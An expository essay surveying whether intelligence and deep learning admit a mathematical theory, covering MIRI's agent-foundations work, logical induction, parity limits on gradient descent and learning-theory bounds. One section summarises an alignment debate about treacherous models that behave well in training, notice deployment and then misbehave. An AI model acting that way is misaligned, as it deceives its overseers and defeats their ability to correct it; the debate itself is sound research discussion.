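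The cannonball problem isolates what the engineers are missing, even though nobody needs such a cannonball. A ball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. The Earth's surface curves away by the same 4.9 metres over a distance of 7.9 kilometres. Without air or mountains in the way, a ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres per second would therefore never land, and the same reasoning explains why the Moon stays up. MIRI's problems were similarly artificial. One was how an agent could be confident that a successor it builds will behave as the agent itself would. Another was how an agent should reason about mathematical facts it has not had time to work out.

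A later reply, *an extended rocket alignment analogy*, agrees that Newtonian mechanics would help a Moon programme, but points out that the engineers had a host of other problems, many at least as difficult. A more basic problem is that readers side with the mathematician because they know that Newton's laws exist and that she is close to finding them. The dispute is over whether minds have anything like those laws, so the analogy explains MIRI's hope but does not support it.

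### Momentum or fitness

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, named this hope "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. He contrasted two useful scientific concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is exactly mass times velocity, so a 2-kilogram ball moving at 3 metres per second has a momentum of 6 kilogram-metres per second whatever it is made of. Fitness, which is roughly an organism's expected number of descendants, has no simple equation in terms of the organism's traits. For example, dark wings hide a moth on sooty bark but expose it on pale bark, so a biologist would need to describe more or less the whole animal and its surroundings to work out its fitness.

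A realist, in Ngo's sense, expects intelligence to resemble momentum. Ngo thought it was more like fitness, mainly because human and animal intelligence is messy, and so are neural networks, the nearest artificial equivalent. He did not count AIXI as the simple theory that realists want, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple description of biology. One could object that people do well at many tasks they did not evolve for, which suggests a general principle. Ngo replied that animals can also thrive in unfamiliar environments, which does not make fitness easier to formalise.

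Critics soon pointed out that the comparison was ambiguous, and Ngo later separated two questions. The first is how lawlike the best description of how intelligence works will be. The second, for which he kept the name "realism about rationality", is whether intelligence is well defined in the limit, meaning that there is a perfect intelligence that better and better minds would approach. Ngo doubted that perfect intelligence made any more sense than perfect fitness. Einstein learned a great deal by imagining what happens at the speed of light, but a biologist who tried to imagine a perfectly fit organism would not know whether it should live forever or have infinitely many offspring, or in what environment. Ngo advised researchers to study how actual intelligence works rather than its ideal limit.

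Leike and Hutter's results on badly chosen languages give this doubt some support, since AIXI is the leading candidate for perfect intelligence.

### Evolution, software and matrix multiplication

Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, accepted that rationality was probably closer to fitness than to momentum, but saw this as no reason to give up on a theory. Fitness is an untidy concept, but it is part of the theory of evolution, which biologists have used to build further theories. Demski's example was kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. In its simplest form, a tendency to help full siblings, who share half their genes, spreads if the siblings gain more than two offspring for every one that the helper gives up. The rule is exact, though those gains are hard to measure in the wild. A theory of intelligence might likewise have a clear structure but inputs that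 are hard to measure.

Ngo answered that Darwin arrived at evolution largely by observing particular organisms, so the analogy may favour studying real minds over reasoning about ideal ones.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the important question was whether a theory of rationality could be precise enough for people to build layers of abstraction on it. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about the machine code underneath, which in turn relies on circuits that nearly always behave as specified. Nobody could design a search engine while thinking about individual circuits. A vaguer theory supports conclusions only about things close to it. For example, evolutionary theory implies that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but that conclusion is only one step from the theory. Shah thought that real AGI systems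 would be at least two steps from any theory of rational agency, and that such theories would always be too imprecise to support conclusions about them.

*Something like realism about rationality* distinguishes this argument from Ngo's. Ngo doubts that a neat theory exists, whereas Shah's argument could succeed even if one does, because the theory might not help make AGI safe. Demski agreed that Shah had found a real point of disagreement. Another participant replied that a system can sometimes work even if its lower layer is imprecise. Some transistors in a computer fail, but the computer still works because its designers allowed for a certain rate of failure. But this requires knowing roughly how large the errors are, and Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would come with error bounds narrow enough to use.

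Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, defended a stronger claim than Demski's. She argued that a general subject should have a simple theory, while a theory of one particular thing should be complicated. There is a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents, for example, but nobody expects a neat equation for the coastline of Africa. Like Africa, the human brain is one arbitrary example shaped by many historical accidents, so its messiness is weak evidence about the theory of minds in general.

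A critic objected that algorithms tend to become more complicated as they get better, citing the multiplication of square matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, though it requires more additions. When his method is applied repeatedly to larger matrices, each doubling of the side length multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight. For a matrix with 1,024 rows, which takes ten doublings, this means about 280 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. The number of operations grows roughly as n^2.81 rather than n³, where n is the number of rows. Later methods have reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but they are far more complicated. The best algorithms for intelligence might be similarly complicated.

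Kosoy replied that there could still be a theory of the problem even if its best algorithms were messy. She thought one of two things was likely. There may be a lowest possible exponent, with an algorithm that reaches it (or comes as close as one likes) and a proof that none can do better, both simple enough for mathematicians to understand. Alternatively, the algorithms may grow more complicated without limit as the exponent falls, and mathematicians may be able to prove that. Either result would explain how the problem's difficulty depends on the resources available, and she expected something similar for intelligence. Such a theory would guide AI engineers as complexity theory guides cryptographers, who use it to learn what kinds of security guarantee they can hope for.

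This is a good answer to the complaint about messy algorithms, but both of Kosoy's cases have a proof that people can find and understand. The critic pointed out that it may be intractable to prove anything about some complicated things, and Legg's last theorem shows that this happens for certain powerful predictors. Matrix multiplication is also an unsettled precedent. Mathematicians know that the lowest exponent is at least 2, since an algorithm has to read all n² entries, but after more than half a century they still do not know whether it is 2 or higher.

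### Logical induction

Realists often cite probability theory as a precedent. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay defending the view that all general intelligence follows one underlying principle, notes that a few simple requirements on good reasoning determine the axioms of probability. The mathematics of reality might constrain general intelligence just as tightly. But the axioms suit only a reasoner with unlimited time to think, because they require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A true statement about the 87,653rd digit of π follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who follows the axioms must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. A real reasoner who has not calculated the digit needs different rules.

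*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed such rules and is one of the best tests of what MIRI's programme could achieve. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75 per cent. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and computer programs called traders buy and sell at those prices. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly publishes theorems.

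Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 by then. Each later purchase earns a certain 50 cents, so the trader's gains grow without limit. A trader exploits the market when its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. Garrabrant and colleagues calculate these losses and gains by valuing the trader's shares under every assignment of truth and falsehood that fits the theorems published so far and the basic rules for "and", "or" and "not".

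A trader can therefore profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it buys ten shares in one sentence at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if neither sentence has a proof of its own.

A reasoner is a logical inductor if its prices meet the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to plan its trades for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

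Garrabrant and colleagues proved by construction that a computable logical inductor exists. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one, giving those further down the list less weight and keeping each within a budget. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain no more than 2^(−n) dollars on day n. Since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1, the combined trader's total gain stays below $1. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, so no efficient trader can exploit it.

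The search succeeds only because traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change. A sentence could, for example, be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below that price a share is worth $1, so a trader should buy, and at 50 cents or above it is worthless, so the trader should sell. If the trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, the market would have no stable price. If it switches gradually, there must be a price at which it does neither, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, extends this to many sentences at once.

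Many desirable properties follow from the criterion, usually because a trader could profit if they failed. For instance, prices settle down, because if a sentence's price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove the individual cases. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the reasoner comes to assign them high probabilities about as quickly as the program can list them, however long their proofs are. If the digits of π are hard to predict, it assigns a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being 7. In the limit, its beliefs obey the ordinary laws of probability, and it predicts at least about as well as Solomonoff's method. This is compatible with Legg's results, because no computer ever reaches the limit.

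The algorithm requires a great deal of computation, because it finds each day's prices by trying possible lists of prices one after another until one works. Garrabrant and colleagues give no specific running time, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and prices. They call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

No logical inductor, however fast, can come with a general, computable bound on how long it takes to learn. Such a bound would give, for any sentence and any level below $1, a day after which the price would stay above that level if the sentence had a proof. The price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1, so a computer that checked higher and higher levels would eventually find the price below one of them after the computed day. By searching for proofs at the same time, it could decide whether any given sentence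 is provable, which is impossible for the same reason that the halting problem is undecidable. The criterion also does not constrain prices on any particular day, so a market could set absurd prices for its first trillion days and still satisfy it if its later prices were reasonable.

Ngo classed logical induction with attempts to study perfect rationality. Demski disagreed, because it was meant to describe reasoners with limited resources and it defines good reasoning by how beliefs improve. Both are partly right, because the traders are limited but the guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens eventually. Logical induction still improves on AIXI as a definition, because a computable algorithm satisfies it. It does much worse on Shah's test, because an engineer building another layer on top of a logical inductor would need to know how accurate its prices were by a given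 day, and the theorems don't include such a figure.

### Later work

MIRI gradually lost confidence that its research would succeed in time. In 2020 it reported that a separate set of mostly unpublished projects, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. In June it parted ways with its agent foundations team, which was responsible for work such as logical induction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another of MIRI's leaders, had come to doubt that this kind of research would produce significant results soon enough, given how quickly AI was advancing. A theory that arrived after AGI would not have served MIRI's purpose. Because their doubt was about timing, it gives little support to Ngo's view that there may be no neat theory to find.

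Kosoy has continued with the learning-theoretic agenda, which aims at guarantees for agents that learn from experience. It addresses a weakness in the Bayesian guarantees described in the previous section. Those guarantees may fail if the learner's list of hypotheses omits the true one, as any real agent's list will, because the world is more complicated than the agent. Since 2020 Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed an approach called infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe part of the world and leave the rest open. Suppose every second bit of a sequence is 0 and the other bits come from a process too complicated for the agent to model. A hypothesis can state the rule for the predictable bits and allow the others to be anything. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. If it may bet $1 at even odds on each of 100 bits, it bets on the 50 predictable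 ones, passes on the rest, and is certain to win $50.

This work has produced theorems of the kind that Kosoy said a theory of intelligence should contain. In 2025 she studied learners that may give several answers at once and that err if they omit the right answer or include one that the true rule forbids. She proved that for every such learning problem, ignoring logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of errors over N predictions either stays constant, grows like the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. In the same year, Appel and Kosoy published bounds on how much reward an agent loses while learning when its hypotheses are incomplete in the way described above. Those bounds apply to a broad class of decision problems, but they do not show whether an agent could do the necessary computation in a reasonable time.

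## Gradient descent over general networks and what theorems can say about it

While theorists looked for guarantees about ideal learners, developers made most of their progress by running gradient descent on large neural networks. Such a network is a general architecture, meaning a parameterised system that can express a very wide class of computations depending on its settings. A pessimist about theory could conclude that AGI will come from local search over general architectures, and that no theorem will settle whether or why the search succeeds. Few writers, if any, defend this whole claim, but many defend parts of it, and the parts fit together into an argument with five premises:

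1. A large network can express almost any computation, so its expressive power explains little about what it learns.
2. No general method can answer questions about what programs do.
3. Finding the best parameters is NP-hard, even for a tiny network.
4. Gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any efficient learning method, so a full account of what it can learn would have to cover all efficient learning.
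5. Theorems about learning need a mathematical description of the data, and nobody has one for language or for the world.

All but the last rest on proved theorems, so most of the disagreement is about what follows from them.

### The Bitter Lesson

The belief that AGI will come from large-scale search owes much to *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. Sutton argued that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Deep search defeated the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. Search combined with learning by self-play succeeded at Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton thought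 researchers overlooked this pattern because they treated computing power as fixed. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much after 20 years, and a method that can use the increase will overtake one that can't.

Sutton also concluded that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He advised researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. He was pessimistic about theories of what a mind contains, but his view leaves room for a theory of learning. He even complained that building in human discoveries makes it "harder to see how the discovering process can be done".

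Later writers mostly think events have proved Sutton right. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) credits OpenAI's success to building a "giant blob of intelligence" while its rivals pursued cleverer designs. It recalls speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's quip that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, thinks large models have proved the lesson truer than Sutton would have dared imagine, but asks where its limits lie. Sublime (2025), in *The AI Race*, disagrees, arguing that deep neural networks have too many limitations to be good candidates for AGI. Even if Sublime is right, the question of what theorems can explain remains, because networks already have abilities that nobody can derive from a theory.

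A dialogue by Azerbayev (2022) comes closest to the pessimist's full claim. Its two characters disagree about the "legibility hypothesis", which holds that people could work out the algorithm for general intelligence contained in the human genome. Gottfried gives this a probability of about 95 per cent. He argues that present methods must be missing a concept, because a child can learn what a giraffe is from one photograph. He adds that a single programmer wrote the Python interpreter, which is also very complex. Edmund puts the probability at perhaps 1 per cent. He replies that the child starts with the results of millions of years of trial and error, and that evolution never selected the algorithm for being easy to understand. He therefore expects AGI to need large networks and gradient descent.

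Edmund's estimate depends on treating the algorithm as an arbitrary program of its length, and nobody could understand most programs of that length. But biologists understand the heart and the genetic code fairly well, even though evolution did not select them for legibility. His argument is also about whether people could design the algorithm themselves. *magna alta doctrina*, an essay on deep learning and the brain, explains why they may not need to. In deep learning, a designer writes only a rough plan for a circuit, and gradient descent fills in the details. The essay says this "infuriates formalists", but they could still hope to prove something about gradient descent itself.

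### Expressive power and Rice's theorem

A simple construction shows why networks can express so much. A common type of unit computes a function r(x) that equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The combination r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2) is zero up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2 and remains zero after that. A network can add up many such triangles, with different positions, widths and heights, to follow any continuous curve as closely as required. The universal approximation theorem extends this to any number of inputs. It guarantees that a single layer of hidden units (units between the input and the output), if large enough, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

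Similar results hold for computation. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) cites the theorem that a network of size on the order of T² can compute any yes-or-no function that a program computes in T steps. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can carry out any computation if they can write and reread unlimited notes.

A plain table of answers is as expressive as a neural network. A table with 2³⁰ rows can represent any yes-or-no function of 30 bits, but filling in some of the rows does not determine the others. Expressive power therefore guarantees that a good setting of the parameters exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new data.

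By Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, no program can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. If a checker could always tell whether a program will ever output the word "launch", a programmer could use it to find out whether any program p stops. The programmer would write a new program that runs p silently and then outputs "launch". This new program outputs the word if and only if p stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Safety and general intelligence are also properties of behaviour, so no checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether it is safe or whether it is generally intelligent.

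This rules out only a checker that works for all programs. Engineers can write a program and its proof together, as a team did in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system. A network of fixed size is easier to check in one respect, because it always finishes after a known number of operations. If its input is 30 bits long, a computer can test all 1.07 billion inputs, so every question about its behaviour is decidable. Testing every input would take too long for larger networks, since an input of 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Other methods can sometimes avoid checking every case. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks with 300 hidden units designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Rice's theorem applies again if a network can run indefinitely with unlimited memory, as an idealised agent might, but even then it does not rule out a proof about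 a particular agent.

### Finding the best parameters

In the late 1980s Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training is NP-hard even for a network with two hidden units and one output unit, where each unit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training here means deciding whether any setting of the weights fits a given set of labelled examples exactly.

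*The hard thing about deep learning* (Zadeh, 2016) explains that a single unit avoids this difficulty because its optimisation problem is convex, which means that every local minimum is also a global one. One unit draws a straight boundary between examples labelled yes and examples labelled no. Two hidden units draw two boundaries. Suppose the output is yes only for examples on the yes side of both. Each no example must then fall on the no side of at least one boundary, and training the network means choosing which. Once that choice is made for every no example, placing each boundary is easy. But 100 no examples allow 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose, and when the number of inputs is large, no quick method is known for finding one that works.

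Developers avoid this difficulty by using far more units than they need. With as many hidden units as examples, a fast method can fit any labels, provided that identical examples have identical labels. It projects the examples onto a line so that no two different examples coincide, then builds a curve through the labels, much like the curve made of triangles. Training also needs only good parameters, not the best possible ones. NP-hardness concerns only the worst case, which may matter little. The simplex method for planning problems, for example, is fast in practice, although some contrived inputs make it extremely slow. The theorem of Blum and Rivest therefore explains why nobody has a guarantee covering all networks and all data, but it doesn't imply that training will fail.

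### Parity

A more telling limit comes from parity, which is simple to state and solve but very hard for gradient descent. The learner sees strings of 30 random bits. A hidden rule selects some of the positions and labels each string "odd" or "even" according to the number of 1s in those positions. There are 2³⁰ possible rules, since each position may or may not count.

Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the rule quickly. In a version with three bits, let s₁, s₂ and s₃ each be 1 if the rule uses that position and 0 if it does not. Suppose the strings 110 and 011 are labelled odd and 111 is labelled even. Then s₁ + s₂ is odd, s₂ + s₃ is odd, and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. Adding s₃ to the odd sum s₁ + s₂ gives an even one, so s₃ must be 1. Then s₂ is 0 and s₁ is 1, so the rule uses the first and third positions. With 30 bits, each example supplies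 one equation in 30 unknowns. Some equations may be redundant, but 40 random examples determine the rule more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

Gradient descent works with averages instead. A small change to a parameter alters the network's output by different amounts on different inputs, and the gradient depends on how well this pattern of changes correlates with the labels. Any two parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so their correlation is zero. The 2³⁰ rules are therefore like perpendicular axes. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of a pattern's correlations with all the rules add up to no more than a fixed total, so their average is at most that total divided by 2³⁰.

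*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) states the result as a bound of G²/2ᵈ on the variance of the gradient from one rule to another, where d is the number of bits and G measures how strongly the parameters affect the output. With 30 bits, the variance is less than a billionth of G², so the typical difference between the gradients for two rules is about G/33,000. An average over m random examples has a sampling error of around 1/√m, so a learner would need about a billion examples to detect the difference, as many as there are possible inputs. Each extra bit doubles the number of examples needed. The paper attributes the failure to the training method, since the network itself may be arbitrarily complex.

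Rules that use only a few positions are easier to learn because there are fewer of them. For example, there are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) found that ordinary networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) learn these short parities in a number of steps close to the computational limit. SGD is the usual form of training, and it estimates each step from one example or a small batch. Accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly, although the parameters move gradually towards the solution throughout.

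### Networks that imitate any efficient learner

*Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), an early version of Abbe and Sandon's paper, points out that some form of gradient descent might learn a parity over many positions even if the average gradient is tiny. Averaging over inputs hides the rule, but the gradients on individual examples can contain enough information to reconstruct it.

Abbe and Sandon turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose some algorithm learns a class of yes-or-no functions of n input bits, and the examples and time it needs are polynomial in n, meaning that they grow no faster than a fixed power of n. Then SGD on a network of polynomial size can learn the same class with nearly the same accuracy. The result requires carefully chosen initial parameters, which lay out something like a computer in which certain connections serve as memory and the others form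 a circuit that runs the learning algorithm. Training uses one example at a time, and each example changes the memory through the ordinary gradient update. For parity, the circuit could carry out Gaussian elimination.

For any fixed power of n, a single starting point works for every class of functions that some algorithm can learn with both the number of examples and the time per example within that limit. The starting point therefore does not depend on the function to be learned and need not be tailored to one class. The result also holds when the updates contain small random errors.

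Noisy gradient descent loses this ability if it computes each step by averaging over all possible inputs. Abbe and Sandon proved that it then cannot learn random parities, whatever the network's starting point. For all sufficiently large n, it fails if it takes fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, even when the noise in each step has a variance as small as 2^(−n/10). If n is 1,000, 2^(n/10) is about 10³⁰.

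They extended this beyond parity with a quantity called cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from the class. For parities over n bits it is 2^(−n), because two random rules are identical with that probability and uncorrelated otherwise. The bound on the learner's accuracy is

accuracy ≤ 1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + cross-predictability)^(1/4)

where m is the number of examples averaged in each step and σ is the size of the noise. J, the "junk flow", adds up the sizes of the gradient steps that the network would take if the labels were random. With 200 bits and an enormous m, the last factor is about 2^(−50), or 10^(−15), so the accuracy stays close to a coin toss unless J/σ is astronomically large. With m = 1 the factor is at least 1 and the bound allows any accuracy, which is consistent with the positive theorem about SGD.

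The positive theorem strengthens the pessimist's fourth premise. A complete account of what gradient descent can learn, from every starting point, would also be a complete account of efficient learning, so it would have to settle famous open problems. Every function that a small circuit computes would be efficiently learnable from examples if NP-hard problems could be solved quickly, but some of those functions are not efficiently learnable if modern cryptography is secure.

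But developers start their networks with random parameters rather than as hand-built computers, so the theorem does not apply to them. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to use their construction in place of the algorithm it imitates. They argue that nobody can prove a limit on deep learning without adding further constraints. For random starting points, they conjecture that training fails if the average squared correlation between the target and the outputs of random networks shrinks faster than any inverse power of n. Similarly, computer scientists cannot characterise everything that ordinary programs do, but they have precise theories of sorting and data compression.

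### The missing description of the data

Any such theory of training must include assumptions about the data, and a small change in them can reverse the result. For example, a parity rule on three positions labels a string "odd" if those positions contain an odd number of 1s. If each bit is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, knowing one of the three bits leaves the chance of "odd" at 50 per cent. Suppose the rule stays the same but each bit is 1 with probability three-quarters. If one relevant bit is 1, the label is odd when the other two match, which has probability 9/16 + 1/16, or 62.5 per cent. If that bit is 0, the chance of "odd" is 37.5 per cent. Each relevant bit is now correlated with the label, so gradient descent can find the three positions one by one.

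So a theorem cannot explain success on real data from the architecture and training method alone. Many theorists assume a convenient distribution for the data. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* (2015) gives the example of latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding topics in documents. It treats a document as if someone had chosen a mixture of topics and then drawn each word at random from one of them. Many elegant theorems about the method hold if documents arise this way. Nobody writes like that, so the theorems do not explain why the method is useful on real documents. The article defends proofs under unrealistic assumptions as groundwork for better ones, but warns that the methods with the best theoretical properties don't always perform best.

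The difficulty is worse for language models because their data include much of what people have written about the world. An exact distribution for such text would have to reflect facts about chemistry, law and human quarrels, and it would contain most of the complexity that Sutton thought researchers should not try to write down. *quick paper review there will be a scientific theory of deep* (2026) considers the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning, and agrees with the reply that the two would probably complement each other. A theory might also need only a few properties of text rather than the exact distribution, but it is unclear which ones.

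### What gradient descent provably learns

Theorists have made progress by specifying the target and asking how many examples gradient descent needs to learn it. One group of theorems, dating from 2018 onward, concerns very wide networks. The more units a network has, the less each parameter must change to fit the data. In a sufficiently wide network with a suitable starting scale, the changes are so small that the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. The loss then behaves like a smooth bowl, and gradient descent provably brings the training error to zero. However, the hidden units barely change, so the network learns no new features (internal quantities that are useful for the task).

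Single-index functions are a simple case where learning a feature matters. The input is d random numbers from a standard normal distribution, but the label depends only on z, a weighted combination of them. The learner has to find the direction given by those weights. In 1,000 dimensions, a random initial guess has an overlap of about 1/√1,000, or 1/32, with the right direction. If the label is correlated with z itself, the gradient is strong from the beginning. If the lowest-degree polynomial pattern in the label has degree k, called the information exponent, the initial signal shrinks to roughly the overlap raised to the power k − 1. For k = 3 and d = 1,000, the signal is about 1/1,000, and plain SGD needs on the order of d², or a million, examples instead of a few thousand.

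The label z³ − 3z has an information exponent of 3. It is uncorrelated with z, because the average of z(z³ − 3z) is the average of z⁴ minus three times the average of z², or 3 − 3 = 0. But the cube of the label is correlated with z, and their average product is 324. A learner that may transform the labels first can therefore find the direction with far fewer examples. *The Generative Leap* (2025) extends this idea to multi-index functions, which depend on several directions, and determines how many examples efficient methods need when they may use any transformation of the labels. The paper proves that the resulting exponent is never larger than the one for untransformed labels.

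When a target has several relevant directions, the order in which a network can find them also matters. Suppose the inputs are bits with values +1 or −1. The product x₁x₂x₃ is a parity, and no single bit or pair of bits gives any information about it. In the staircase function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, however, the first term gives x₁ a strong gradient. Once the network has learned x₁, the second term makes x₂ useful, and then the third makes x₃ useful. The leap is the largest number of new variables that the network must find at once, which is 3 for the product alone and 1 for the staircase. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) reviews these results and gives a figure of roughly dᴸ examples for d inputs and a leap of L. With 1,000 inputs, this means about a billion examples for the product and about a thousand for the staircase, apart from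 constants and logarithmic factors.

That paper's main theorem shows that a standard two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn most multi-index functions from a number of examples roughly proportional to d. This is close to the fewest that any method could use, because determining a direction in d dimensions takes about d pieces of information. Earlier methods with comparable efficiency exploited the special structure of the problem and were not ordinary neural networks. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves a related result for kernel regression, which predicts a label from the labels of similar examples. It shows how to extract the relevant directions by measuring which changes to the input most alter the fitted prediction. This kind of feature learning can therefore be described mathematically without relying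 on the details of neural networks.

The staircase also helps explain why the failure on parity is weak evidence about language models. A person working out a long parity would keep a running answer, "odd so far" or "even so far", and update it after each relevant bit. Each update depends only on the previous answer and the next bit. In 2022 Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved that networks can learn parity efficiently if the training data include these intermediate answers. Human writing is full of worked steps, from arithmetic to legal reasoning, which may be partly why gradient descent succeeds on it. This extrapolation is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows how to calculate the leap of English prose.

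For specified targets, these theorems explain in detail why gradient descent succeeds and how much data it needs, which refutes the claim that mathematics cannot explain its success. They do not yet provide guarantees for any system of practical importance. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory makes the wrong assumptions and takes the wrong limits. It proposes a better theory, probably based on singular learning theory, which studies statistical models where many parameter settings produce the same function.

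### Whether Bayesian guarantees carry over

Another way to obtain guarantees would be to prove them for an ideal Bayesian learner and then show that trained networks resemble it. Alignment researchers tested this idea in a 2021 exchange that began with *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Michael Cohen's post about a theorem he and his colleagues had proved. The inner alignment problem is that training may produce a system that performs well but pursues a goal of its own, so it could behave well until it has an opportunity to do damage.

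Cohen's learner imitates a human demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the human what to do. Suppose three models give "press the button" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. The lowest probability is 0.1 both for pressing and for not pressing, so the learner asks for help 80 per cent of the time. As long as the true model is in the set, the learner is never more likely than the human to take any given action. The theorem therefore limits the probability of any event that would have been unlikely with the human in control. It also shows that requests for help become rare. It assumes realizability, which here means that the true model has some weight in the learner's initial beliefs.

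Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, asked how often the learner would need help. Vanessa Kosoy sketched an answer for a simplified case in which the human's choices are not random. Suppose the true model has an initial weight of at least δ and all the treacherous models together have at most ε. The learner asks only when the two possible answers have nearly equal support, so at first each request eliminates about half of the remaining weight. Later, each request eliminates at least one model, and at most about ε/δ models are left. The total number of requests is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ. If δ is one in a million and ε is one in a thousand, the learner makes about 10 requests and then at most 1,000 more. Christiano accepted the calculation but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also expected efficient learners to run one model most of the time, in which case consulting many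 would take far more computation.

Evan Hubinger, who had written about the inner alignment problem, raised the same difficulty about gradient descent. The theorem's protection depends on the learner consulting every plausible model, including the true one. Local search produces only one model, which tends to be the good performer that is easiest to reach. It would be "cold comfort" that a better model existed elsewhere. Hubinger also thought that training several networks from different starting points might not help much, because he expected networks from the same process to make similar choices.

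Kosoy denied that the two kinds of learner were sharply divided. She expected any effective learning algorithm to approximate a Bayesian one, meaning it would need few examples relative to some rich set of initial beliefs. She suggested training a network in artificial environments to make predictions only when it could be confident and to ask for help otherwise. Testing it in n such environments could reduce the chance of failure to around 1/n. Hubinger objected that a capable system would notice when it had left training, for example by reading text from the internet, and could start to misbehave then. Kosoy replied that this could not happen if the real environment came from the same distribution as the artificial ones, because the system could not tell them apart. Hubinger agreed that, if realizability meant that the real environment came from this distribution, the difficulty lay in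 that assumption, but he seriously doubted it would hold in practice.

By the end, the two had traced much of their disagreement to the missing description of the data, but the question about search remained. In a May 2021 follow-up, *formal inner alignment prospectus*, Abram Demski argued that if people could specify exactly what they wanted, including the training data and the learner's initial beliefs, the best possible result of the search would be aligned by definition. The only inner alignment problem left would be that an imperfect search could be manipulated. A Bayesian theorem cannot address that problem by itself, because an ideal Bayesian learner considers every hypothesis and has no search to manipulate.

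## Why trained networks generalise, and the bounds that failed to explain it

The theorems about parity and staircase functions depend on where the data come from. Statistical learning theory, a mature theory dating from work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis around 1970, offers guarantees for any source of data, provided that the training examples and the new ones come from the same source. Its main question is when a learner that makes few errors on its training data will also make few on new data. Its standard answer does not work for large neural networks, and researchers have spent the past decade working out why and looking for a better one.

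### PAC learning and capacity

The usual definition of successful learning derives from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. A learner's true error is the probability that it mislabels a new example. The learner is "probably approximately correct", or PAC, if, given enough examples, its true error is very likely to be close to the lowest achievable by any rule available to it. The number of examples needed may depend on how likely and how close the definition requires this to be, but the same number must be enough for every source of data.

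A bad rule can look good by luck. Suppose a rule mislabels 30 per cent of new images. The chance that it mislabels fewer than 25 per cent of 1,000 random training images is at most e^(−5), or 0.7 per cent. But if a learner picks the best of 1,000 such rules, one of them could easily look that good by chance. With 5,000 images, the chance for a single rule falls to at most e^(−25), and the chance that any of the 1,000 rules looks that good is below one in 70 million. A learner with more rules to choose from therefore needs more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rules.

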